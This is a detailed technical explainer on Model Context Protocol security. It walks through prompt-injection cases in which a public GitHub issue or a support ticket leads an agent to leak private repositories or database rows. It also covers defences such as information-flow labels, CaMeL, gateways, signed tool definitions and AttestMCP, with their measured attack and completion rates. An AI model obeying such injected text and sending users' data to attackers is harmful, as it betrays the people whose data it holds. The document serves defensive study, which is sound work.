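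The client must therefore record which authorization server it chose before it opens the browser, and any issuer's name in the response must match that record exactly, down to a slash at the end. What the client does when the name is missing depends on what the authorization server has announced:

| Authorization server announced that it sends its name | Name in the response | What the client does |
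|---|---|---|
| Yes | Present | Compares it with the record |
| Yes | Missing | Rejects the response |
| No | Present | Compares it with the record |
| No | Missing | Continues |

The check in the last row isn't always possible, because authorization servers SHOULD send their name but don't have to. If an honest server omits it, the client has nothing to check. The maintainers expect to change this SHOULD to a MUST in a future revision.

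According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, clients must also store the credentials they receive at registration under the name of the authorization server that issued them, and must not use them with a different one. An MCP server can change which authorization server it points to, so without this rule, a malicious server might get a client to send credentials to the wrong authorization server.

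### From registration to published documents

With dynamic registration, a client sends its name and redirect URIs to an authorization server and receives an ID. If the server accepts anyone, an attacker can register under a familiar name with their own redirect URI.

Carleton and Parecki (2025), in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, proposed an additional way for clients to register, in which the client's ID is a web address where its developer publishes a short document, such as this:

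```json
{
  "client_id": "https://chat.example.com/client.json",
  "client_name": "Example Chat",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"]
}
```

The authorization server fetches the document when a login starts. It must check that the `client_id` matches the document's address exactly and that the login's redirect URI is on the document's list. An attacker can copy the client's ID but can't add a redirect URI to a document on someone else's website.

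MCP adopted these documents in November 2025 and deprecated dynamic registration in July 2026. According to MCP's list of deprecated features, dynamic registration can be removed no earlier than the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027. Until then, MCP's *Client Registration* (2026) recommends that clients use an ID they registered in advance if they have one, then a metadata document, then dynamic registration. If none of these works, the client should ask the user to enter the details.

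Obsidian Security expects the change to make proxies less common, since services would no longer need to support dynamic registration to accept unknown MCP clients. However, only three of the 78 MCP authorization servers it tested supported the documents. Proxies will still need per-client consent, because an attacker can publish a document on their own website and become a properly identified client that the user has never approved.

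Metadata documents are weakest for programs on the user's computer. These programs usually receive the authorization code at a `localhost` address, which refers to the same machine. The document shows who controls the website, but not which program is listening at that address. A malicious local program could present the real client's ID and collect the code while the consent screen shows the real client's name. Authorization servers must therefore display the redirect URI's hostname and SHOULD add a warning when a client uses only `localhost` addresses.

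The documents also expose authorization servers to server-side request forgery, since they now fetch addresses supplied by strangers. The guidance recommends blocking private addresses.

### Two scans of public servers

For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) scanned the public internet for MCP servers four times in July 2026. The candidates came from eleven sources, including package registries, MCP directories, web certificate records and search engines for internet-connected devices. The last scan started from about 4,110 addresses. Padilla confirmed 640 servers in total, counting only those that completed the older opening handshake.

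Padilla then ran automated security tests on 414 of them, checked the most serious findings by hand and reported 68 vulnerabilities to the developers. For example, a document search passed users' text to its database unsafely, and another tool would fetch internal addresses at its cloud provider. Requiring a login would have let fewer people exploit these flaws, but wouldn't have fixed them.

Of the 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) didn't use OAuth. Some of these used fixed tokens or API keys instead, so not all of them were open to anyone. The one scan that reported how many servers had tools requiring no credentials found 106 out of 464 (about 23%).

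The 91.8% is also too high as an estimate for public servers in general, because Padilla left out servers that answered the first contact with an authentication error. A server that follows MCP's authorization rules normally responds this way to a client without a token.

An earlier study, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live servers through two search engines and classified all of them:

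| Access | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

By this count, just under 70% of servers didn't use OAuth.

An open server isn't necessarily vulnerable. A server that offers only public documentation or weather forecasts may have no reason to require a login. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, with more than 5,000 records that included names, phone numbers and addresses. Whether a server should be open depends on what its tools can reach, and neither percentage measures that.

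Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to run system commands without access controls. Padilla identified them by their names and descriptions, so the count may include some that run safely in a sandbox. The study has other limits. Padilla worked alone, the automated tests rely on rules of thumb whose error rates Padilla hasn't measured, and the scans couldn't reach local servers. The set of servers also changes quickly. Of the 464 servers in the third scan, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later.

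Using OAuth doesn't make a server safe either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in every one:

| Flaw | Servers out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Lets an anonymous client register any redirect URI | 114 |
| Accepts logins without PKCE, or with a weaker form of it | 81 |
| Doesn't show the redirect URI on the consent page | 72 |
| Accepts a redirect URI that differs from the registered one | 28 |

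Zhou and colleagues tested only servers that offered dynamic registration and allowed outsiders to complete a login, so these servers aren't typical of all those that use OAuth. To exploit the most common flaw, an attacker still has to get a user to follow a link, and the user must either approve the access or have an earlier approval that the server reuses. The missing PKCE checks are harder to excuse, because MCP has required clients to use PKCE since March 2025 and an authorization server can refuse logins without it.

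### What a valid token doesn't show

Before accepting a token, the notes server checks that an authorization server it trusts issued the token to a certain client, for use on this server, with certain scopes. These checks don't prove that the caller is that client, because anyone who copied an ordinary token would also pass them.

The token also contains nothing about the particular call. Ana may have approved `notes:write` weeks ago to correct one note. Her client attaches the same token whether she has just asked for a change, the model has misinterpreted her request, or text in a document has caused the model to make the call.

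Hardy's capabilities would narrow this gap because the user would grant access to a file by choosing it. In MCP, Ana grants access to her notes in general, and the model later chooses one by name. A server could define a scope for each note, but Ana would then have to go through the authorization server every time she wanted to edit a different one.

For an action that needs stronger evidence, such as deleting an account, a remote server can use URL-mode elicitation to have the user log in and confirm the specific action on the server's own page. A malicious client can't supply that confirmation just by sending `accept`.

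## Hostile content and data flow between tools

Data can leak even when every server is honest, every token is valid and the user has permitted every call. Suppose Ana allowed her assistant to use the notes server and an email server weeks ago. The assistant now follows the instructions that the stranger added to the meeting notes in the earlier example, and emails her other notes to an outside address. Both servers have done what their tool definitions describe, and Ana's own client made the call to send the email with a valid token.

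### One context for every server's results

The two servers never communicate with each other, but the model reads results from both in the same conversation. Text from one server can therefore end up in the arguments of a call to the other, or determine which call the model makes.

A tool call has no field for where its arguments came from, so text passed as an argument arrives with no record of its origin. A finished Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal sets out a convention for attaching trace identifiers to requests, which operators use to follow one operation through several programs. A trace might show that the client read a file before it sent an email, but not that the file's text led to the email.

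The host knows which server sent each result and could record this, but it can't reliably tell which parts of the conversation influenced a particular tool-call argument. Searching earlier results could find the source of an email address that the model copied exactly, but would miss private notes that the model had summarized.

### A public issue that exposed private repositories

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can open an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates how an issue can expose a user's private repositories:

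1. An attacker opens an issue on the user's public repository and includes instructions for an agent.
2. The user connects Claude Desktop to GitHub's official server and asks it to look at the open issues.
3. The agent reads the attacker's issue and then fetches data from the user's private repositories.
4. The agent opens a pull request (a proposed change) on the public repository. Anyone can now read the names of the user's private projects, their salary and their plan to move to South America.

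GitHub's access rules kept the attacker out of the private repositories, and the model, Claude 4 Opus, had safety training. Claude Desktop asked for approval of each call by default, but Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow". No rule limited the agent to the repository the user had asked about, and no program tracked which data was private. The demonstration covers one model from 2025 and gives no success rate, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed.

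Invariant Labs argues that GitHub can't fix the problem by patching its server, because the weakness lies in the agent system as a whole. It recommends a rule that allows only one repository per session. A program outside the model enforces the rule by blocking any call that names a different repository from earlier calls. This works regardless of what the model has read, but it also blocks legitimate work across repositories, such as copying a fix from a private project to a public one.

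GitHub has nevertheless added a partial safeguard. In August 2025, its remote server began scanning tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as access tokens and blocking calls that contain them, though most users can override the block, according to GitHub (2025). This wouldn't have stopped the demonstrated leak, because a salary doesn't look like a token, and GitHub acknowledges that the scan doesn't prevent leaks of other data.

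In December, GitHub (2025) announced that the server now sanitizes content by default and has a new lockdown mode. According to GitHub's documentation, lockdown mode in public repositories shows the model only items from people with permission to push changes. This would have hidden the attacker's issue, but it would also hide bug reports from ordinary users, which are often why people ask an agent to read the issues.

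Lockdown mode can protect against a misled model because the server does the filtering, but only if the filter works correctly. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529* describes a flaw in multi-user deployments. When filtering content for one user, the server could reuse another user's view of a repository, which could let an outsider's text through.

### A support ticket and a database

The security company General Analysis demonstrated a similar leak in 2025 with Supabase's database server. In the demonstration, a developer uses Cursor to list the latest support tickets. One ticket, written by an attacker posing as a customer, contains instructions for the agent. The agent reads private data from the database and writes it into a text field that the attacker can see.

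The database had row-level security, rules that limit which rows each user may read. Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025) notes that the agent connected with a role that bypasses those rules. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replies that MCP itself doesn't bypass them, but acknowledges that the server in this case ran with higher privileges. The rules therefore limited what the attacker could read directly, but not what the agent could read once it was misled.

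The agent in the demonstration wrote to the database, so the server can't have been in read-only mode. That mode would have stopped the agent from leaking data by writing it to the database. But Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in read-only mode, and a tool from another server could send out whatever the agent had read.

By September 2025, Supabase had also wrapped query results in warnings that told the model not to follow instructions in the results, and had experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. Both measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. The company knew of no customer who had lost data this way, but it advised developers never to connect an agent to production data. It also planned access tokens with narrower permissions and a setting to restrict risky behaviour when a project holds real customer data.

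### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination behind these leaks:

| Element | GitHub case | Supabase case | Ana's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Private repositories | Database tables | Her other notes |
| Untrusted content | A public issue | A support ticket | A stranger's edit |
| A way to send data out | A public pull request | A field the attacker can read | Email |

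This kind of theft requires private data to steal, untrusted content through which the attacker can reach the model, and a way to send the data out. Removing any one of the three prevents it.

Capability negotiation can't detect a dangerous combination of tools. Each client exchanges flags with a single server, and the `tools` flag is the same whether a tool reads a diary or posts to a public website. Even a full description of a server's tools wouldn't show what else the host had connected. Model Context Protocol therefore describes the risk as a property of the session. Its example combines a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code. The code tool may be built into the host, in which case no server declares it.

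The host can see all the tools, but current annotations don't help it much in spotting risky combinations. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026) points out that no hint marks access to sensitive data, and that `openWorldHint` covers both reading outside content and sending data out. A host that refused every combination of these three abilities would also block much ordinary work, since an email account alone contains private messages, receives text from strangers and can send data anywhere.

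### Labels that follow the data

A more precise approach is **information-flow control**, in which software outside the model labels each piece of data and checks the labels before an action. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes integrity labels, which mark data as trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality labels, which list who may read the data.

When the model produces something from several sources, the result gets the most restrictive combination of their labels. It is untrusted if any source was untrusted. If the sources have reader lists R₁ to Rₙ, only people on every list may read the result:

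R = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

If every recipient in a set D is already an allowed reader (D ⊆ R), the host can send the result to D without asking.

In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to handle the unanswered emails in his inbox. Priya has sent him confidential sales figures, and Marco has written to him too. A reply based on both messages may be read only by people allowed to read both: {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The agent therefore can't send it to Marco without approval. Here the rule catches an ordinary mistake, with no attacker involved. In the GitHub case, reading the issue and the private data would make the agent's context both untrusted and private, and a policy would block it from posting publicly.

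The simplest version keeps one label for the whole conversation, and that label can only become more restrictive. If Ana's assistant reads one untrusted note, everything it writes later in that conversation is labeled untrusted, even if the note had no influence on it. Researchers call this label creep.

*Sightline* (2026) reduces label creep by estimating which inputs influenced a call and keeping only their labels. In its test, none of 34 attack calls got past a policy that blocks consequential actions based on untrusted data. With so few calls, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 10%. Estimating influence also weakens the guarantee labels are supposed to provide, since a missed influence removes a label the policy needed.

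### CaMeL's fixed plan

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, combines labels with a plan that the model writes before any untrusted text arrives. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes its main parts. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to find the seed supplier's address in Tuesday's notes and send the supplier her order list.

1. A privileged model receives Ana's request and the tool definitions, but no tool results. It writes a short program.
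2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs to find something in untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model can return a value, such as an email address, but can't call tools.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and permitted readers. CaMeL calls these labels "capabilities", though they are neither MCP's flags nor the older kind of reference to a resource.
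5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels of the arguments against a policy for that tool.

The program might look like this:

```python
notes = read_file("notes/tuesday.txt")
address = extract("the seed supplier's email address", notes)
order = read_file("garden/order.txt")
send_email(to=address, body=order)
```

Hostile text in the notes can't make this program read or send another file, because the program has no such step. But it can lead the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, and the fixed plan would then send the order there. The policy has to catch this by checking whether the recipient came from a file that strangers can edit. If so, it can block the email or require Ana to confirm the address.

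The plan protects against hostile results but not hostile tool definitions, because the privileged model reads the definitions. That model also has to plan how to process results that it hasn't seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needed a full description of each tool's output to complete a reasonable share of tasks. MCP lets servers publish an output schema but doesn't require one, so someone would have to write the missing descriptions.

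### What CaMeL blocks and what it costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking and workplace chat, with attacks hidden in tool results. Tallam and Miller give CaMeL's original completion rate as 67%. Later tests by other groups found the same strong security but often much lower completion. *SecureClaw* (2026) and *AgentSys* (2026) compared their own systems with CaMeL on AgentDojo. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, with and without its policy checks.

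| Test of CaMeL | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (29.9%) |
| *AgentSys* | 0% | 30.0% |
| Garby and colleagues, policy checks off | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 (66.7%) |
| Garby and colleagues, policy checks on | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) |

All three groups were presenting rival designs and may not have tuned CaMeL as carefully as their own. Missing descriptions of tool outputs could also explain some of the difference from the original result. Even so, the last two rows come from the same setup, where the policy checks nearly halved the number of completed tasks.

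Part of this drop in completed tasks comes from the tasks themselves. Garby and colleagues report a similar drop for TypeGuard, a system that enforces comparable policies in a different way. On AgentDojo's workplace chat tasks, it completed 15 of 21 with policies off and 8 with them on. Its developers observed that many of the tasks require data flows that no secure policy would allow. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay a bill according to a file that strangers can edit, a strict system has to refuse or ask the user.

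CaMeL also uses more computation than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median task. Someone also has to write and maintain a policy for every tool, which Tallam and Miller expect to become hard to manage in companies with hundreds of tools.

Most of the protection in the banking test came from the fixed plan. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a step that wouldn't appear in a normal plan for the task. But a plan can still let an attacker choose which tool calls are made. When the user asked CaMeL to follow a file's instructions precisely, the privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whichever tool call the file named. An attack succeeded this way when policy checks were off.

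Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL updates a variable's label when the program assigns it a value, but a program can reveal a secret by skipping an assignment. For example, if a variable stays "true" only when an account balance is high, its value reveals something about the balance, yet CaMeL may still label it public.

### Designs from 2026

Garby and colleagues built an agent called RANDORI on a small programming language. They gave machine-checked proofs that the language's label tracking is sound, including for skipped assignments. RANDORI first tests its program on artificial data, so it can correct mistakes without reading anything untrusted. It can also mark places in the program where it will accept an untrusted value, but it must do so before it sees the real data.

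With GPT-5.2, RANDORI completed 75% of the banking tasks with its checks on, twice CaMeL's rate. The test has only 16 different tasks, so the margin of error is about 19 percentage points. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded. Both involved a request to pay the bill in a text file, where the attacker had substituted a false bill. RANDORI had marked the file's contents as acceptable, and labels can't distinguish a real bill from a forged one in the same file. Removing the option to accept untrusted values stopped the attack but lowered completion on the other two models by 10 to 13 points.

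*SecureClaw* keeps the usual loop, in which the model sees each result before choosing its next step. It completed 59 of 97 tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL in the same test, and let through 4 of 629 attacks. *CapLite* (2026) compared several defences on small models and also measured their token use:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
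| *CapLite* | 0 | 29.0% | 17,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 of 13,935 | About the same | 93,700 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| Progent | 676 | 40.6% | 63,400 |

The undefended agent used 28,000 tokens per task, so strong protection doesn't have to use more computation. It did come with fewer completed tasks, since the three defences that completed more also let more attacks through. Small models complete fewer tasks in general, so these completion rates are weak evidence of what a leading model could do.

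Fixed plans are harder to use when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, because it usually needs to see each screen before deciding what to click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the model write plans with many branches in advance. These agents kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models achieved without this restriction. An attacker couldn't add steps, but could still steer an agent into a harmful branch. For example, a fake cookie notice in an advertisement could trigger the part of the plan that closes cookie notices and send the agent to a malicious website.

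Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks can make it look stronger than it is. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one defence that works outside the model, using both ordinary attacks and adaptive ones designed to get around it. Ordinary attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and adaptive attacks 2.6%. An earlier study found that adaptive attacks raised the success rate from near zero to over 90% against defences that rely on the model itself. The 2026 test was very small (n = 3) and didn't include CaMeL, so it offers only modest support for placing defences outside the model.

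### Labels in the protocol

MCP could carry labels without a major redesign, since its messages already have a `_meta` field for extra information. Microsoft has built a prototype that uses it. In that format, Ana's client might send the following call, shown here without the protocol's own metadata:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "seeds@example.com",
    "body": "(order list)"
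  },
  "_meta": {
    "com.github.ifc/labels": {
      "$": { "integrity": "untrusted", "confidentiality": "public" },
      "$.arguments.body": {
        "integrity": "trusted",
        "confidentiality": ["ana"]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The `$` label applies to the whole call, and the other label applies to the email body. The labels let a policy detect that the call depends on untrusted data and would send text to someone who isn't on the text's reader list. Clients and servers that don't recognise the labels can ignore them.

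GitHub's server can already label its results as trusted or untrusted. According to its documentation on pkg.go.dev, files in public repositories are untrusted because outsiders can contribute to them, while files in private repositories are trusted because only collaborators can change them. The labels depend on who can edit a file, not on where its text came from, so if a collaborator pasted a stranger's email into a private file, the server would still label the file trusted.

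SEP-1913 is a proposal to add trust and sensitivity labels to the protocol's requests and results. These would include hints for private data and malicious activity, and a record of sources. Results such as search listings could have a separate label for each item, according to a summary in *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025). Dumbris writes that sensitivity could only rise during a session, and the list of sources would keep growing.

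GitHub's server takes the opposite approach and gives each mixed result a single label, which is private if any item in the result is private. According to the documentation, once the items are in the same context, the model can copy them anywhere together. This reasoning holds for a host that gives the whole result to one model. An interpreter like CaMeL's can keep the items apart, so separate labels would let it do more with the public ones.

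SEP-1913 was still a draft in March 2026, and it doesn't appear in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) index of accepted and final proposals as of late November. An MCP interest group is considering it along with other annotations, but the group can only make recommendations. Microsoft plans to work with the MCP community on a proposal for both labels and policies.

### What a client would still have to do

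A client would first have to decide whose labels to believe, because a malicious server can label its own output as trusted. For servers it doesn't know, the client can assign cautious labels itself. Microsoft suggests treating results from tools that reach the outside world as untrusted, and results from tools that require a login as private.

The host would also have to carry the labels through the model, since no server can observe which results the model used. If the agent saves private text to a file and reads it back the next day, the host has to restore the labels, or the text will look harmless. The same applies to hostile text, which can persist in files that several tools or sessions share, as Gaire and colleagues note.

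Every route by which data can leave needs a check, including the host's own tools. The host may have to look up who can read the destination, as Microsoft's prototype does when it fetches the members of a chat channel before posting there. The labels can also reveal information, because a reader list sent with a call shows the server who has access to the data. A host that makes all the decisions itself could leave the labels out of calls to servers that don't need them.

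So far, Microsoft and GitHub have added experimental support to GitHub's Copilot command-line program. The program keeps one label for the whole context and enforces policies only for selected tools on GitHub's server, so it wouldn't protect Ana's notes.

When a call breaks a policy, the host has to block it or ask the user. Asking has the same weaknesses as other permission prompts, though labels should make the prompts less frequent and more specific. For example, the host could tell Ana that the recipient's address came from a file that strangers can edit, instead of just asking whether to allow `send_email`.

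## Gateways, signed definitions and attestation

The labels above protect Ana's notes only if her host checks them. A company with thousands of employees can't easily confirm how each person has set up their host, and the operator of a remote server can't confirm it at all. Several designs therefore involve another party, such as a gateway that inspects messages, a publisher that signs tool definitions or an authority that vouches for servers.

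### Gateways and the routing headers

A **gateway** is a program that receives clients' messages and forwards them to remote servers. A company could use one to let its staff search their notes but not delete them. Before July 2026, a gateway had to parse the body of each message to find out which tool it called. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) now requires clients to copy the method and the tool's name into headers, the short labelled lines at the top of a web request. A search might look like this:

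```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: search_notes

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 21,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_notes",
    "arguments": { "phrase": "seed order" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
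      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

When a client reads a resource, `Mcp-Name` contains the resource's address, so a gateway can block a single file. HTTPS encrypts both the headers and the body, so the gateway still has to decrypt each request, and the new headers only save it from parsing the body. But most load balancers and web firewalls can already apply rules to headers, according to Model Context Protocol's *2243 http standardization*, which proposed the change. A company may therefore not need software written for MCP.

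### Why servers compare the header with the body

Suppose a malicious client writes `search_notes` in the header and `delete_note` in the body. The gateway reads the header and lets the request through, and the server reads the body and deletes the note. Servers must therefore compare the two and reject any mismatch with error code -32020 (`HeaderMismatch`). They must also reject requests that lack a required header.

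How well a gateway can block `delete_note` depends on who is misbehaving:

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| A misled model requests the deletion through an honest client | The gateway blocks the call, because the client copies the real name into the header |
| A malicious client puts a false name in the header | The gateway forwards the call, and an honest server rejects it |
| A malicious server deletes notes whenever someone calls `search_notes` | The call goes through |
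| The client connects to the server directly, or runs it locally over stdio | The gateway never receives the call |

In the second case, the gateway relies on a check by the server. Servers that follow an older revision don't make this check, so a gateway that enforces rules on headers SHOULD reject requests that name an older version or no version. Many clients still use the older handshake, so the gateway has to either reject their requests or parse their messages itself.

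### What a tool's name leaves out

The tool name `send_email` is the same whether the message goes to a colleague or an attacker. The specification's example tool `execute_sql` runs any database query, so its name doesn't show whether a call reads a table or deletes it.

Servers can expose more by marking a parameter in the tool's schema with `x-mcp-header`. Clients must then copy the parameter's value into its own header. In the example, the server marks the region where a query should run but not the query itself. If an email server marked the recipient, a gateway could allow only addresses within the company. However, the proposal advises against marking personal data, because gateways and logging systems can read the headers. That advice seems to cover email addresses, so developers who follow it would leave out the value the gateway most needs.

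The Model Context Protocol release announcement says gateways can "route and authorize on headers directly", but the proposal says gateways and servers must not trust header values copied from a tool's arguments for security decisions, because a model or a malicious client may have chosen them. A gateway can safely refuse a call because of a header, but it shouldn't use one to grant access. If a header names a customer account, for example, the operator has to check separately that the logged-in user may use that account.

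Request headers also don't show what the server sends back, including its requests for sampling or elicitation, so a gateway has to read the replies to block such requests. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a gateway that scans responses for threats, denies a request if any of the gateway's own components fails, and records every decision. Its scanner has the same weakness as scanners for tool definitions.

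### The NSA's advice

The US National Security Agency published *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* in May 2026, two months before the current revision. The guidance describes MCP-aware security proxies as limited and still maturing, and advises caution in using them with sensitive data.

For outbound connections, it recommends an ordinary filtering proxy that allows only specific addresses and access methods, or a product that detects data leaks. Such a proxy doesn't need to support MCP, and it can also cover local servers if the network forces all outgoing traffic through it. However, it can't determine whether data sent to an approved address should have gone there.

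The agency also recommends signing messages, giving them expiry times and protecting them against replay, in which an attacker resends a genuine message. HTTPS protects a message on each connection, but a gateway between two connections decrypts the message and could change it. A signature inside the message would reveal the change. The signature check would also fail if the gateway had legitimately removed a password, so a company that wants both signed messages and password removal has to decide whose signature the recipient should check.

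*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a signed envelope of this kind around MCP's existing messages, along with signed tool definitions. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards, and was due to expire in September 2026.

### Signed and versioned tool definitions

A client that pins definitions by their hashes, as described earlier, can detect a change but not who made it. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose that publishers sign their definitions. A publisher has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which clients use to check its signatures. ETDI, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, works as follows:

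1. The publisher signs the whole definition, including the description, the schemas, a version number and the permissions the tool needs.
2. The client checks the signature before it shows the tool to the user or the model.
3. When the user approves the tool, the client stores the version, the permissions and a hash of the definition.
4. If a later definition has a new version number, the client asks the user again. If the content has changed but the version number hasn't, the client reports tampering and also asks again.

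The signature helps most when an attacker controls a server but doesn't have the publisher's signing key. *MCP-38* describes an attacker who compromises an approved server and adds instructions to the description of its `read_file` tool. If the publisher keeps the key on another computer, the attacker can't sign the new description, so the client rejects it even if the user doesn't notice the change.

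Signatures don't protect against a dishonest publisher, who can sign a poisoned description. Bhatt and colleagues claim that ETDI counters tool poisoning, but they use the term for a tool that impersonates a trusted one. Signatures prevent such impersonation if the client has the real publisher's public key.

ETDI also wouldn't reliably catch the rug pull in the paper's own example, where a wallpaper tool keeps its name and version but its publisher changes the code so that it also uploads financial files. Bhatt and colleagues suggest including a hash of the tool's programming interface in the definition, but the publisher computes that hash and could add the upload without changing the interface. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* that a signature proves who published the exact bytes, but not what the code does when it runs.

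The paper adds a policy engine, a separate program that decides whether a tool may perform an action in the current context. It could allow a tool to read files only during working hours, or forbid one tool from triggering another. The engine can restrict even a validly signed tool, but only if every access goes through it. A local server that opens files directly bypasses the engine.

Bhatt and colleagues built a demonstration from MCP's Python library but report no measurements of attacks prevented, added delay or users' responses to repeated approval requests. Clients would need new code to check signatures, and most clients Huang and colleagues tested didn't check definitions at all.

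### What the official registry verifies

The MCP project runs a public registry, still in preview, that lists servers and where to get them. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains that the registry verifies who controls a server's name. A developer has to log in to the GitHub account `ana` to publish `io.github.ana/notes`, or prove control of the domain `example.com` to publish under `com.example`. Only the owners of a GitHub organisation can publish under its name, so that ordinary members can't overwrite its servers.

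Most registry entries point to a package on another site, such as npm, which distributes JavaScript code. The registry also checks that the package contains the server's registry name, so an attacker can't list someone else's package as their own. An attacker can still publish a malicious package under their own account with a name that looks familiar.

| Item | What the registry checks | What it leaves to others |
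|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Control of the GitHub account or domain | Whether the publisher is honest |
| Package | That it contains the registry name | Scanning the code |
| Downloadable MCPB bundle | That the entry includes a hash of the file | Comparing the hash with the file, which clients do before installation |
| Published version | That its entry doesn't change | Whether the software it points to changes |

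The last row matters most for remote servers, because the registry fixes the address in an entry but not the program running there. Container images can have the same problem, because an entry may identify an image by a tag, which the publisher can later move to a different image. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* also allows an entry to use a digest, a hash that identifies one exact image.

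The MCP Registry removes malware when its maintainers find it, but keeps servers with security vulnerabilities. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation" and leaves closer review to package sites and other directories. A registry entry is therefore good evidence of who published a server, but almost no evidence that the server is safe.

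### Attestation and AttestMCP

With **attestation**, a party the client trusts signs a statement about a server. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes an extension called AttestMCP, in which companies that make AI products would run certificate authorities. These would check a server developer's domain or package account and issue a certificate listing the capabilities the server may claim. The certificate doesn't prove which program the server is running, so the server's code can still change after certification.

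Under AttestMCP, each message also carries a code computed with a secret key, along with a timestamp and a random value that the client accepts only once. The client marks sampling prompts with the name of the server they came from, and it asks the user before data from one server can reach another.

The secret key protects messages from an attacker between the client and the server, but not from a compromised server, which holds the key and can use it to send malicious messages that pass authentication.

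### Maloyan and Namiot's measurements

The researchers assembled 847 attack scenarios. They adapted 398 from AgentDojo and 312 from InjecAgent, another set of prompt injection tests, and wrote the other 137 for features of MCP. They ran the scenarios on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B with five MCP servers. For comparison, they also gave the models the same tools as direct function calls, without MCP.

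| Attack | Success without MCP | Success with MCP | Success with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in a resource | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| One server attacking through another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Injection through sampling | – | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

Sampling attacks succeeded 58.3% of the time against Claude, 71.4% against GPT-4o and 72.1% against Llama. Depending on the model, 42% to 61% extracted sensitive data and 32% to 45% had effects that lasted into later sessions. When one server was compromised, the attack success rate rose with the total number of servers, from 47.8% with one to 58.4% with two, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five.

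AttestMCP added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 once the client had stored the certificate, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to answer.

Maloyan and Namiot also measured how separating servers affects ordinary work:

| Data flow between servers | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| After the user agrees | 31.7% | 87.4% |
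| Forbidden | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Strict separation reduces the number of completed tasks by about a third because many tasks need data to pass between servers, such as reading a configuration file with one server and then querying a database with another. Instructing the model not to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation lowered the attack success rate from 61.3% to 47.2%.

### Problems with the results

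Maloyan and Namiot conclude that MCP's design "amplifies attack success rates by 23–41%". These figures are percentage-point differences, and the range omits the smallest of the three, 16.6 points for hostile text in a resource.

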